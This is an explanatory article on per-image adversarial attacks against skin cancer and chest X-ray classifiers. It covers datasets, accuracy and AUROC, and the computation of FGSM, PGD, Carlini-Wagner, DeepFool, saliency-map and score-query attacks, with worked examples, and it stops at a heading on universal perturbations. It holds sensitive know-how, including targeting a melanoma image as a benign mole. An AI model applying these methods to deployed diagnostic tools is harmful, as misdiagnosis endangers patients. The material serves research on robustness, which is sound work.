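# Input-dependent adversarial attacks on skin cancer and pneumonia classifiers

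## Background: the classifiers and the discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In medical imaging, the input is an image, such as a close-up of a mole or a chest X-ray, and the output is a diagnosis. The change to the pixel values is called the perturbation. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) describes adversarial attacks as manipulations that aim to change the network's prediction while preserving the image's content, such as whether it is healthy or diseased.

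An input-dependent, or per-image, attack computes a separate perturbation for each image. Researchers began running such attacks on skin lesion and chest X-ray classifiers in 2018. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) called these attacks difficult because they require a lot of computation, and turned to universal perturbations, single fixed changes that cause errors on most images. Whether per-image attacks do require that much computation depends on how the classifiers compute a diagnosis.

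### From everyday photographs to diagnoses

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes an image through many layers, each of which combines small patches of the layer before it, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Finding good weights from a random start takes more labelled images than most hospitals can supply. Medical groups therefore usually begin with a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of everyday photographs. They replace its last layer with one that has an output for each diagnosis, then continue the training on medical images. This method, called fine-tuning, is a form of transfer learning. According to *Identifying Medical Diagnoses and Treatable Diseases by Image-Based Deep Learning* (2018), it needs only a fraction of the data that conventional training does.

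Hirano and colleagues fine-tuned seven network designs, adjusting every layer rather than only the new one. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned one design, ResNet-50, for all their tasks. They remarked that nearly all the most successful published methods in medical computer vision start from the same small set of ImageNet networks, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess which one a classifier uses. In an early exception, *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) trained two large networks from scratch.

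The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. If a skin network gives "malignant" a logit of 2 and "benign" a logit of 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the classifier predicts "malignant". For chest X-rays where one patient can have several findings at once, the classifier instead gives each finding its own probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities need not sum to 1.

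Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For the mole above, the loss is about 0.13 if it is malignant and about 2.13 if it is benign. A procedure called backpropagation computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Together these slopes form the gradient, and training repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

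Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, with the weights held fixed. This gradient contains one slope for every pixel value, or 150,528 slopes for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. From each slope, an attacker can tell whether to brighten or darken that value to raise the loss, which makes the correct diagnosis less probable. Almost all the attacks relevant here build on this gradient.

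### The image collections

Dermoscopy is photography of the skin through an illuminated magnifying lens, which brings out pigment patterns that are hard to see with the naked eye. The main public source of these images is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Hirano and colleagues used its 2018 challenge set, which has 10,015 images in seven classes of very uneven size. Their training and test sets together contain 6,705 melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles) and 1,113 melanomas, but only 115 dermatofibromas (harmless skin growths). Finlayson and colleagues used ISIC images for the simpler task of classifying melanocytic lesions as benign or malignant.

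The Dermofit library is much smaller, with 1,300 images that experts labeled in ten classes and tissue examination confirmed. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues used it in *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) and describe the images as dermatoscopic. They trained three networks on images from half of the patients, roughly 650 pictures, and tested them on the rest. The networks reached accuracies between 71% and 81% on unaltered test images.

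Chest X-ray collections are larger but less reliably labeled. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) released 108,948 frontal X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with labels for eight diseases. They later expanded the set to 112,120 images and 14 findings and named it ChestX-ray14. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. Two annotators read 900 of the reports by hand and found that 88.9% of the software's pneumonia labels were supported by the reports. This check did not test whether the reports themselves were correct.

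In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) present a Stanford dataset of the same name, with 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients. Software labelled these too, but with a third value, "uncertain", for hedged wording in a report. Pneumonia shows why that value was needed, since 2.44% of studies in the training data are positive for it and 8.34% are uncertain. Irvin and colleagues included pneumonia "despite being a clinical diagnosis", meaning one that cannot be made from an image alone, but left it out of the five findings on which they compared their model with radiologists.

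The third chest collection consists of children's X-rays and is the one with a plain pneumonia label. Kermany (2018) published it in *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, with training and test images from separate patients. It contains 1,583 normal images and 4,273 with pneumonia, all from patients aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* counts 2,780 of the pneumonia cases as bacterial and 1,493 as viral. Two doctors labelled the images and a third checked the test set, but it is unclear whether they used any clinical information beyond the X-ray. Researchers have repeatedly used the set, sometimes in repackaged form. For instance, *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* uses the same 5,856 images under the name PneumoniaMNIST.

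### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's answer matches the label. It can be misleading when one label is rare. In ChestX-ray14, only 1,353 of the 112,120 images carry the pneumonia label, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 98.8% accurate on this collection and would miss every pneumonia case.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Chance performance is 0.5, and a program that gives every image the same score does no better. An AUROC of 0 means that every diseased image ranks below every healthy one, so reversing the ranking would make it perfect.

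Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell pneumothorax (air in the chest outside the lung, which makes the lung collapse) from "no finding" on ChestX-ray14 images. Before any attack, it had an accuracy of 93.99% and an AUROC of 0.61. Finlayson and colleagues trained the same architecture for the same task on the same dataset and got an accuracy of 94.9% and an AUROC of 0.937. Although the two models had similar accuracy, the first was only slightly better than chance at ranking images with pneumothorax above those without it, so a collapse in its performance under attack means less.

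Accuracy is more informative when the classes are balanced. Hirano and colleagues drew equal numbers of normal and pneumonia images from the Kermany set, 1,800 for training and 540 for testing, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Their seven networks had an average accuracy of 98.4%.

### What "pneumonia classifier" means here

Researchers in this field use the term "pneumonia classifier" loosely. Hirano and colleagues cite earlier work as having shown vulnerability in pneumonia classification from chest X-rays, but the early attack studies on chest X-rays mostly tested other classification tasks. Finlayson and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested pneumothorax classifiers. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues merged all 14 findings of ChestX-ray14 into one class, "disease". *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) attacked models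 that predict several CheXpert findings at once.

| Study | Images | Question put to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | ChestX-ray14 | Pneumothorax or no finding |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | ChestX-ray14 | Any of 14 findings, or none |
| Ma and colleagues | ChestX-ray14 | Pneumothorax or no finding; versions with mass and nodule added |
| *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* | CheXpert | Several findings at once |
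| Hirano and colleagues (universal perturbations) | Kermany set | Pneumonia or normal |

An attack works in much the same way on a pneumothorax classifier as on a pneumonia classifier, since a network has an input gradient whatever its labels mean. The distinction matters more for medical conclusions, because pneumonia is a harder and vaguer target. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) built a true pneumonia classifier: a 121-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet, with a single output for the probability of pneumonia. Positive cases were rare, so they weighted the loss to make each one count for more. A version of the network for all 14 findings reached an AUROC of 0.889 for pneumothorax but only 0.768 for pneumonia. They note that pneumonia is often vague on X-rays and can overlap with other diagnoses, and that radiologists disagree about it considerably.

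That figure looks odd next to the 98.4% on the Kermany images, but the two are different measures and not directly comparable. The tasks also differ in ways that probably matter a good deal. The first dataset has text-mined labels and counts every other chest disease as negative, while the Kermany dataset has doctors' labels and compares small children with pneumonia to small children with normal X-rays, so a result for "pneumonia" on one may not hold on the other.

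### The discovery, 2013 and 2014

People were deliberately deceiving classifiers well before deep learning. Finlayson and colleagues trace the practice back at least to spammers, who misspelled words or added innocent ones to get past filters, and they describe the later work on images as a rediscovery. The attacks on images were new in how little they had to change the input.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon. Szegedy and colleagues tested the common assumption that a network which classifies an image correctly will also classify nearly identical images correctly. They picked a wrong label and used optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation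 that would produce it while keeping every pixel in its valid range. For every network and image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to distinguish from the original by eye.

Random noise is much less effective than adversarial perturbations. When noise made images of handwritten digits hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made for one network often caused errors in others, including networks trained on different images, although they had expected the exact perturbation to be a chance result of one training run.

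Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Early guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity or overfitting. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the average size of a weight is $m$. If every input value moves by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of values, even though no single value moves by more than $\epsilon$.

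In an invented example with 150,528 input values and an average weight of 0.01, shifting each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, changes the sum by about 5.9. This is more than the lead of 2 that decided the diagnosis in the mole example above.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose components that behave in nearly linear ways because these are easier to train. If this near-linearity explained adversarial examples, a single, quickly computed step along the signs of the input gradient should be enough to produce them. This technique, the fast gradient sign method, worked on a wide range of models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes their best-known illustration, in which an unnoticeable perturbation changes a model's prediction from "panda" to "gibbon".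 The success of such a crude method supports the linear explanation, as they argued, but does not rule out other contributing causes.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights, and computes gradients directly on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. They can instead compute the perturbation on their own surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target, or send the target many slightly different images and estimate the gradient from its outputs.

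Studies define white-box and black-box attacks differently. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues call an attack white-box when the network that classifies the altered image was also used to produce it. Their white-box results therefore include methods that use only the network's scores or final label, without its gradients. Finlayson and colleagues produced their black-box attacks using a separately trained model with the same architecture as the target, so their attacker knows the target's design but not its weights. An outsider might know much less than that about a commercial product.

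Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. With two classes, such as pneumothorax and no finding, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong label. With the seven ISIC classes, the distinction matters for the patient. An untargeted attack on a melanoma image might succeed by producing "basal cell carcinoma", another skin cancer, which would still send the patient to a doctor. An attack that targets "melanocytic nevus" would make the classifier label the cancer as an ordinary mole.

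## How a perturbation is computed for one image

An attacker who wants to mislead a classifier on one image starts with the image $x$, its correct label $y$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on how far any pixel value may move. The task is to find the change $\delta$ that raises the loss as much as possible within that limit. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write it as

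$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with fixed weights $\theta$, $L$ is the loss, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The altered values must also stay within the valid pixel range. A higher loss usually makes the network choose another diagnosis, but Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that none of the methods they used guarantees this.

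*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses three measures of the size of a change. $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, as above. $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. $L_0$ is the number of pixels that change. A faint change across a whole X-ray is small in $L_\infty$ and large in $L_0$, and a single white dot is the reverse. Ma and colleagues attribute the popularity of $L_\infty$ to its agreement with human perception, but Carlini and Wagner hold that no measure captures perceived similarity perfectly.

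### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixel values. If $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for pixel value $i$, then a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, which gives

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

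The computation uses only the sign of each slope, so a pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. It needs one gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

An invented classifier with three pixels, each between 0 and 1, is small enough to work by hand. Its score is

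$$z = 4a - 3b + 5c - 1.5$$

and its probability of "malignant" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the softmax for two classes, with $z$ as the lead of the "malignant" logit over the "benign" one. A lesion that really is malignant has the pixels (0.5, 0.4, 0.2). The score is 2 − 1.2 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.3, the probability is 57%, and the classifier correctly answers "malignant".

The loss at this point is −ln 0.574, or 0.55, and its slope with respect to $z$ is −0.43. Multiplying that slope by the three weights gives the gradient for the pixels, about (−1.70, +1.28, −2.13). FGSM moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ = 0.03 in the direction of its gradient's sign, which changes the pixels to (0.47, 0.43, 0.17). The score falls by 0.03 × (4 + 3 + 5) = 0.36, to 1.88 − 1.29 + 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.06. The probability of "malignant" is now 49%, so the classification changes to "benign".

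No other change within 0.03 per pixel could have lowered this score further. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, and the three-pixel classifier is a logistic regression model. For a deep network, FGSM is only an approximation.

Attackers sometimes try several values of $\epsilon$ instead of fixing one beforehand. In the example, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 leaves the score at 0.18 and 0.02 leaves it at 0.06. The label flips just above 0.025. The direction stays the same, so each trial needs only a forward pass and no new gradient. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used software that searches this way for the smallest perturbation that flips the label, so their perturbations differ in size from image to image.

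### Why many pixels help

The attack on the three-pixel classifier needed a change of more than 0.025, which is over six of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, even though the classifier has large weights. Changing each pixel by a single step lowers its score by just 0.05. In the earlier example with 150,528 input values, the average weight was only 0.01, a four-hundredth of the average here, but changing every value by one step shifted the score by about 5.9. That is enough to lower a score of 3, or a 95% probability of "malignant", to −2.9, or 5%.

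The shift depends on changing each value in the right direction. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the contributions would cancel out. With every weight 0.01 in size, the score would typically move by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than with the right directions. Random noise of the same strength is therefore much less harmful.

Researchers disagree about how well this reasoning describes real networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that an image and its FGSM version lie in a region where the network is exactly linear, and found that they did not. The network changed slope significantly more often along the FGSM direction than along a random direction. Carlini and Wagner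 followed the target class's logit along the straight line between images and their adversarial versions and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, since a path can have many small bends and still run roughly straight. But because of the bends, a gradient computed at the original image becomes less reliable as the image moves away from it.

### Several small steps

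The basic iterative method deals with this by recomputing the gradient along the way. Kurakin and colleagues start from the original image and repeat

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\}$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\epsilon$. The clip function returns any value that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted one. On a scale of 0 to 255 with $\epsilon$ = 8, a value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that began at 3 must stay between 0 and 11. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. That makes 10 gradients for an $\epsilon$ of 8 and 20 for an $\epsilon$ of 16.

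On everyday photographs, the iterative method misled the network more often than FGSM for budgets below 48. FGSM caught up only at larger budgets, where its noise began to destroy the image and eventually made it unrecognizable even to people. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version that lowers the loss for the class the network considers least likely, because untargeted attacks on a network with 1,000 classes often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. An attacker could use the same formula against a skin classifier, with "melanocytic nevus" as the target class.

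Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a network's resistance. It runs as follows:

1. Add to every pixel value a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
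3. Project the result: return any value outside the budget or the valid range to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

Mądry and colleagues use the name PGD for the iterative method in general, while Ma and colleagues use it only for the version with a random start.

In the three-pixel example, suppose the random start is (0.51, 0.38, 0.215), with a score of 0.475, and $\alpha$ is 0.02. The first step gives (0.49, 0.40, 0.195) and a score of 0.235. The second gives (0.47, 0.42, 0.175) and a score of −0.005, which is already "benign". The third gives (0.45, 0.44, 0.155), but all three values are more than 0.03 from the original, so projection returns them to (0.47, 0.43, 0.17). FGSM found this same image with one gradient, because extra steps have no advantage over one step when the score is linear. In a deep network, the slopes differ at each new point,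 and later steps can correct earlier ones.

According to Ma and colleagues, the step size is usually at least $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, and less than $\epsilon$. With smaller steps, an attack that starts at the original image could not change any pixel by the full $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, they used 7 steps of 2 with an $\epsilon$ of 8, and 20 steps for their hardest test.

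An attacker can also run PGD from several random starts and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starts on each of a few images and found that the final losses were very close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD, but their evidence came from small images and did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. More computation helped modestly in their tests. On a digit classifier they had trained to resist attacks, 40 steps from one start reduced accuracy to 93.2%, while 100 steps from each of 20 starts, which requires 50 times as many gradients, reduced it to 89.3%.

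Some later attacks keep this loop and replace only the gradient. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* writes three of them, together with FGSM and PGD, as one update rule. One variant adds momentum, a running total of earlier gradients, so that a single unusual gradient cannot reverse the direction of the search. Another randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient. Both are meant to make the perturbation more effective against other networks, and both still use one gradient per step.

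### The smallest change that works

The problem can also be turned around. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss, the attacker looks for the smallest change that gives the image a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Gradient methods are hard to apply to the condition on the label because it is either true or false and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised $c\,|\delta| + L(x+\delta, t)$, where the constant $c$ sets how heavily larger changes are penalised. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that chooses its steps by estimating the curvature of the loss from recent gradients. They then searched over $c$ for the smallest change that still produced the label. This method would find the exact smallest change if the loss were bowl-shaped,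 but for a neural network it finds an approximation. Every value of $c$ requires a new optimisation with its own series of gradients, so the total number of gradients is not fixed.

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty but rebuilt the rest. Their $L_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The function $g$ is the amount by which the target class trails its strongest rival. It reaches zero when the target draws level, and the constant $\kappa$ sets how big a lead the attacker wants beyond that.

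Carlini and Wagner used logits because probabilities barely change with the input when a network is confident. For a loss based on the target's probability, the average slope was about half a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial one. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search would then be far too large near the end, and the search would overshoot. They compared seven loss formulas and found about a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy, the loss earlier attacks had used.

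"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" writes each pixel value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which stays in the valid range of 0 to 1 for any $w$, so the optimiser can change $w$ without clipping. Its comparison of loss formulas used binary search to try 20 values of $c$ for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value, which makes 200,000 steps. Most of these were a safety margin, since 1,000 steps per value usually came within 5% of the best result. Finally, every pixel is rounded to a whole brightness level. If rounding undoes the attack, a search that changes one pixel value at a time can restore it.

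In the three-pixel example, let the target class "benign" have a logit of 0, so that $g$ equals $z$ until $z$ reaches zero. With $c$ = 0.01, the minimizing perturbation leaves the score at 0.05, which is still "malignant". For $c$ of 0.012 or more, the minimizing perturbation is (−0.024, +0.018, −0.03), which puts the image exactly on the boundary. A small positive $\kappa$, with a slightly larger $c$, moves the image across the boundary.

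In medical studies, "Carlini-Wagner" can refer to an attack that takes much less computation than the original. Ma and colleagues used an $L_\infty$ version that they ran through PGD, with the same sign steps and projection. Each step lowers the lead of the correct class's logit instead of raising the cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues had run such an attack with 30 steps, so an attack called "Carlini-Wagner" may use 30 gradients or 200,000.

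DeepFool has no target and no constant to tune. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with the linear case, which has an exact solution. If the score is $z$ and the weights are $w$, the shortest route to the boundary is

$$\delta = -\frac{z}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For the three-pixel classifier, the squared weights sum to 50 and 0.3/50 is 0.006, so the change is (−0.024, +0.018, −0.03). The Carlini-Wagner formula gives the same change. DeepFool multiplies it by 1.02 to cross the decision boundary, which brings the score to −0.006. Before that multiplication, the change has a straight-line length of 0.042, compared with 0.052 for the FGSM perturbation. However, it changes one pixel by 0.03, while changing all three pixels by equal amounts would take only slightly more than 0.025 per pixel. The smallest perturbation therefore depends on whether size is measured by straight-line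 length or by the largest change to any pixel.

In each round, DeepFool approximates a deep network as linear around the current image, takes the step that would reach the decision boundary under that approximation, and computes new gradients. It stops when the label changes. With several classes, it finds the nearest boundary by dividing the gap between the current label's score and each other class's score by the rate at which that gap can shrink. A class that is behind by 3 but can gain 30 per unit of distance is closer than one that is behind by 2 and can gain 10. Each round requires one gradient per class, or seven for the seven ISIC skin classes.

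DeepFool's perturbation is not guaranteed to be minimal, but in practice it is small. On GoogLeNet, which classifies everyday photographs, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's length for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. Part of that gap arises because the comparison measured both in $L_2$ and used the same $\epsilon$ for FGSM on every image, large enough to mislead the network on 90% of them. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on another photograph classifier, their $L_2$ attack found changes about a third as large as DeepFool's.

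### Saliency maps

A saliency-map attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced the attack and reports a 97% success rate while changing an average of 4.02% of the input values. The attacker computes how every class score responds to every pixel, and looks for pixels whose change would raise the target class's score and lower the others.

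Carlini and Wagner describe the version of the attack that changes pixel values in pairs. For two pixel values $p$ and $q$, let $\alpha_{pq}$ be the combined slope of the target's score and $\beta_{pq}$ the combined slope of all other scores. Among pairs with a positive $\alpha_{pq}$ and a negative $\beta_{pq}$, the attack picks the one with the largest $-\alpha_{pq}\beta_{pq}$. It sets both values to an extreme, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the label changes or too many pixels have changed.

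A one-pixel version of the attack on the three-pixel classifier would change $c$, which has the largest weight. Lowering $c$ from 0.2 to 0 reduces the score by 1.0, to −0.7, and the probability of "malignant" drops to 33%. Pixel $a$ has a smaller weight but can fall further, so setting it to 0 would have reduced the score by 2.0. The map doesn't show this because it records only the slope for each pixel, not how far the pixel's value can change.

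Each round computes one gradient per class, although the formula above needs only two, one for the target's score and one for the sum of the other scores. The pair search takes more computation than the gradients, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion pairs of values to compare. Carlini and Wagner could not run this search on images of 299 by 299 pixels, and success fell sharply without it. Paschali and colleagues, who used a saliency-map attack on skin lesions, say it estimates the effect of each single pixel.

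### Attacks that use only the output scores

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can estimate them by sending altered images to the classifier and reading its probabilities. The three-pixel classifier gives the original image a 57.4% probability of "malignant". Raising $a$ alone by 0.01 changes this to 58.4%, raising $b$ alone by the same amount changes it to 56.7%, and raising $c$ alone changes it to 58.7%. From these four queries, the attacker learns that the probability rises with $a$ and $c$ and falls with $b$, and FGSM requires only these directions. The same procedure on a 224 by 224 colour image takes 150,529 queries, one for the original and one for each value.

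Local search, as Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe it, searches greedily for the pixels to which the model is most sensitive and alters those, without testing every pixel. The number of queries is roughly the number of pixels tried per round times the number of rounds. The single-pixel attack alters only one pixel. On a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale X-ray, trying both black and white at every position would take at most 100,352 queries. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used both attacks but published no query counts.

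The counts below are for one 224 by 224 pixel colour image and a classifier with seven classes. A search for a universal perturbation uses many images.

| Attack | Gradients or queries |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 gradient |
| Basic iterative method, $\epsilon$ = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale | 10 gradients |
| PGD, 20 steps from one start | 20 gradients |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 gradients |
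| Carlini-Wagner, $L_\infty$ version through PGD, 30 steps | 30 gradients |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ version, 20 values of $c$ | 200,000 gradients |
| L-BFGS | A series of gradients for each value of $c$ |
| DeepFool | 7 gradients per round |
| Saliency map | 7 gradients per round, plus the search over pairs |
| One full gradient estimated from scores | 150,529 queries |

### Why budgets need a pixel scale

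The budget $\epsilon$ is in the units of the network's input, which differ between studies. Some use pixel values from 0 to 1, some from −1 to 1, and some from 0 to 255. An $\epsilon$ of 0.03 allows a change of 7.65 brightness levels on the first scale, 3.8 on the second, and 0.03 on the third. Saving the image in whole levels erases the 0.03 change.

Mądry and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 for digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and 8 for photographs, whose values range from 0 to 255. On the 0 to 1 scale, the photograph budget is about 0.031, so the digit budget is almost ten times larger. The digit budget is also fairly close to being too large to be meaningful because, as they remark, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 on that scale can turn any image into uniform grey.

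Goodfellow and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.007 for their best-known illustration. They explain that this equals one brightness level of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixels to its own scale, which implies a range almost 2 wide. On a scale of 0 to 1, 0.007 would be nearly two brightness levels. For small colour photographs, they used an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 after rescaling the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so converting it to brightness levels requires the details of that rescaling.

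Values of $\epsilon$ can be hard to compare even within one medical paper. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* sets $\epsilon$ to 0.3 in its attack experiments and to 4/255 in its defence experiments. If both values refer to pixels between 0 and 1, the first budget is about 19 times the second and allows changes of up to 76 brightness levels. If 0.3 refers to pixels rescaled to a wider range, the real change could be much smaller.

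Paschali and colleagues do not give $\epsilon$ for their skin lesion attacks. They instead report a structural similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 between the original and altered images. Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. It cannot be converted into a per-pixel limit, because a faint change across the whole image and a strong change in one corner can produce the same value.

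## How these attacks differ from universal perturbations, patches and ordinary distortions

With FGSM, PGD and the other methods above, the attacker replaces an image $x$ with $x + r(x)$, where $r$ is a rule that gives each image its own perturbation. With a universal perturbation, the attacker replaces $x$ with $x + r$, where $r$ is the same for every image. Both kinds of perturbation can stay within the same size budget and be equally hard to see.

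Hirano and colleagues used the phrase "input-dependent adversarial attacks" for attacks that use an individual perturbation for each image. They applied it to earlier medical studies, including those by Finlayson and colleagues and by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, and wrote that previous studies had considered only such attacks. This is slightly overstated, because Finlayson and colleagues had also tested patches designed to work on any image, which they called universal.

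### When one perturbation is enough

In a linear classifier, the best perturbation hardly depends on the image. The three-pixel classifier above has the score $z = 4a - 3b + 5c - 1.5$, so its slopes are 4, −3 and 5 for every image. The correct label only determines whether the attacker wants to lower or raise the score. With a budget of 0.03, FGSM therefore adds (−0.03, +0.03, −0.03) to every malignant image and (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03) to every benign image.

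An attacker who wants malignant lesions to be classified as benign can compute the first of these perturbations once and reuse it. It lowers every score by 0.36, which flips every malignant image that scored below 0.36. Images with higher scores are still classified as malignant, but no other perturbation within the budget would have flipped them either. Although the FGSM formula contains $x$, the result for this classifier depends on the image only through its label.

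DeepFool's perturbations for the same classifier vary only in length. They all point in the same direction and are just long enough to reach the boundary, so an image with a score of 0.6 gets a perturbation twice as long as one with a score of 0.3.

Two images with the same label can need different changes to fool a nonlinear classifier. Suppose a classifier scores two-pixel images as $a \times b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the pixel values and can be negative, and it labels an image "malignant" when the score is above 0.8. The images (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both score 1. Subtracting 0.2 from both pixels lowers the first image's score to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which changes its label to "benign". The same change raises the second image's score to (−1.2) × (−1.2) = 1.44, further above the threshold.

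The gradient of this score is $(b, a)$, which is (1, 1) at the first image and (−1, −1) at the second. FGSM would therefore subtract 0.2 from both pixels of the first image and add 0.2 to both pixels of the second, bringing each image's score to 0.64.

One perturbation can still flip both images if the budget is large enough. A fixed change $(r_1, r_2)$ gives them the scores

$$1 + (r_1 + r_2) + r_1 r_2 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - (r_1 + r_2) + r_1 r_2$$

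The average of the two is $1 + r_1 r_2$, so both can drop below 0.8 only if $r_1 r_2$ is below −0.2. This requires changing at least one pixel by more than 0.447. Raising $a$ by 0.45 and lowering $b$ by 0.45 works, and leaves both images at 0.7975. With a separate perturbation for each image, a budget of 0.106 is enough. Reusing one perturbation in this example therefore requires a budget more than four times as large.

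### Universal perturbations on real networks

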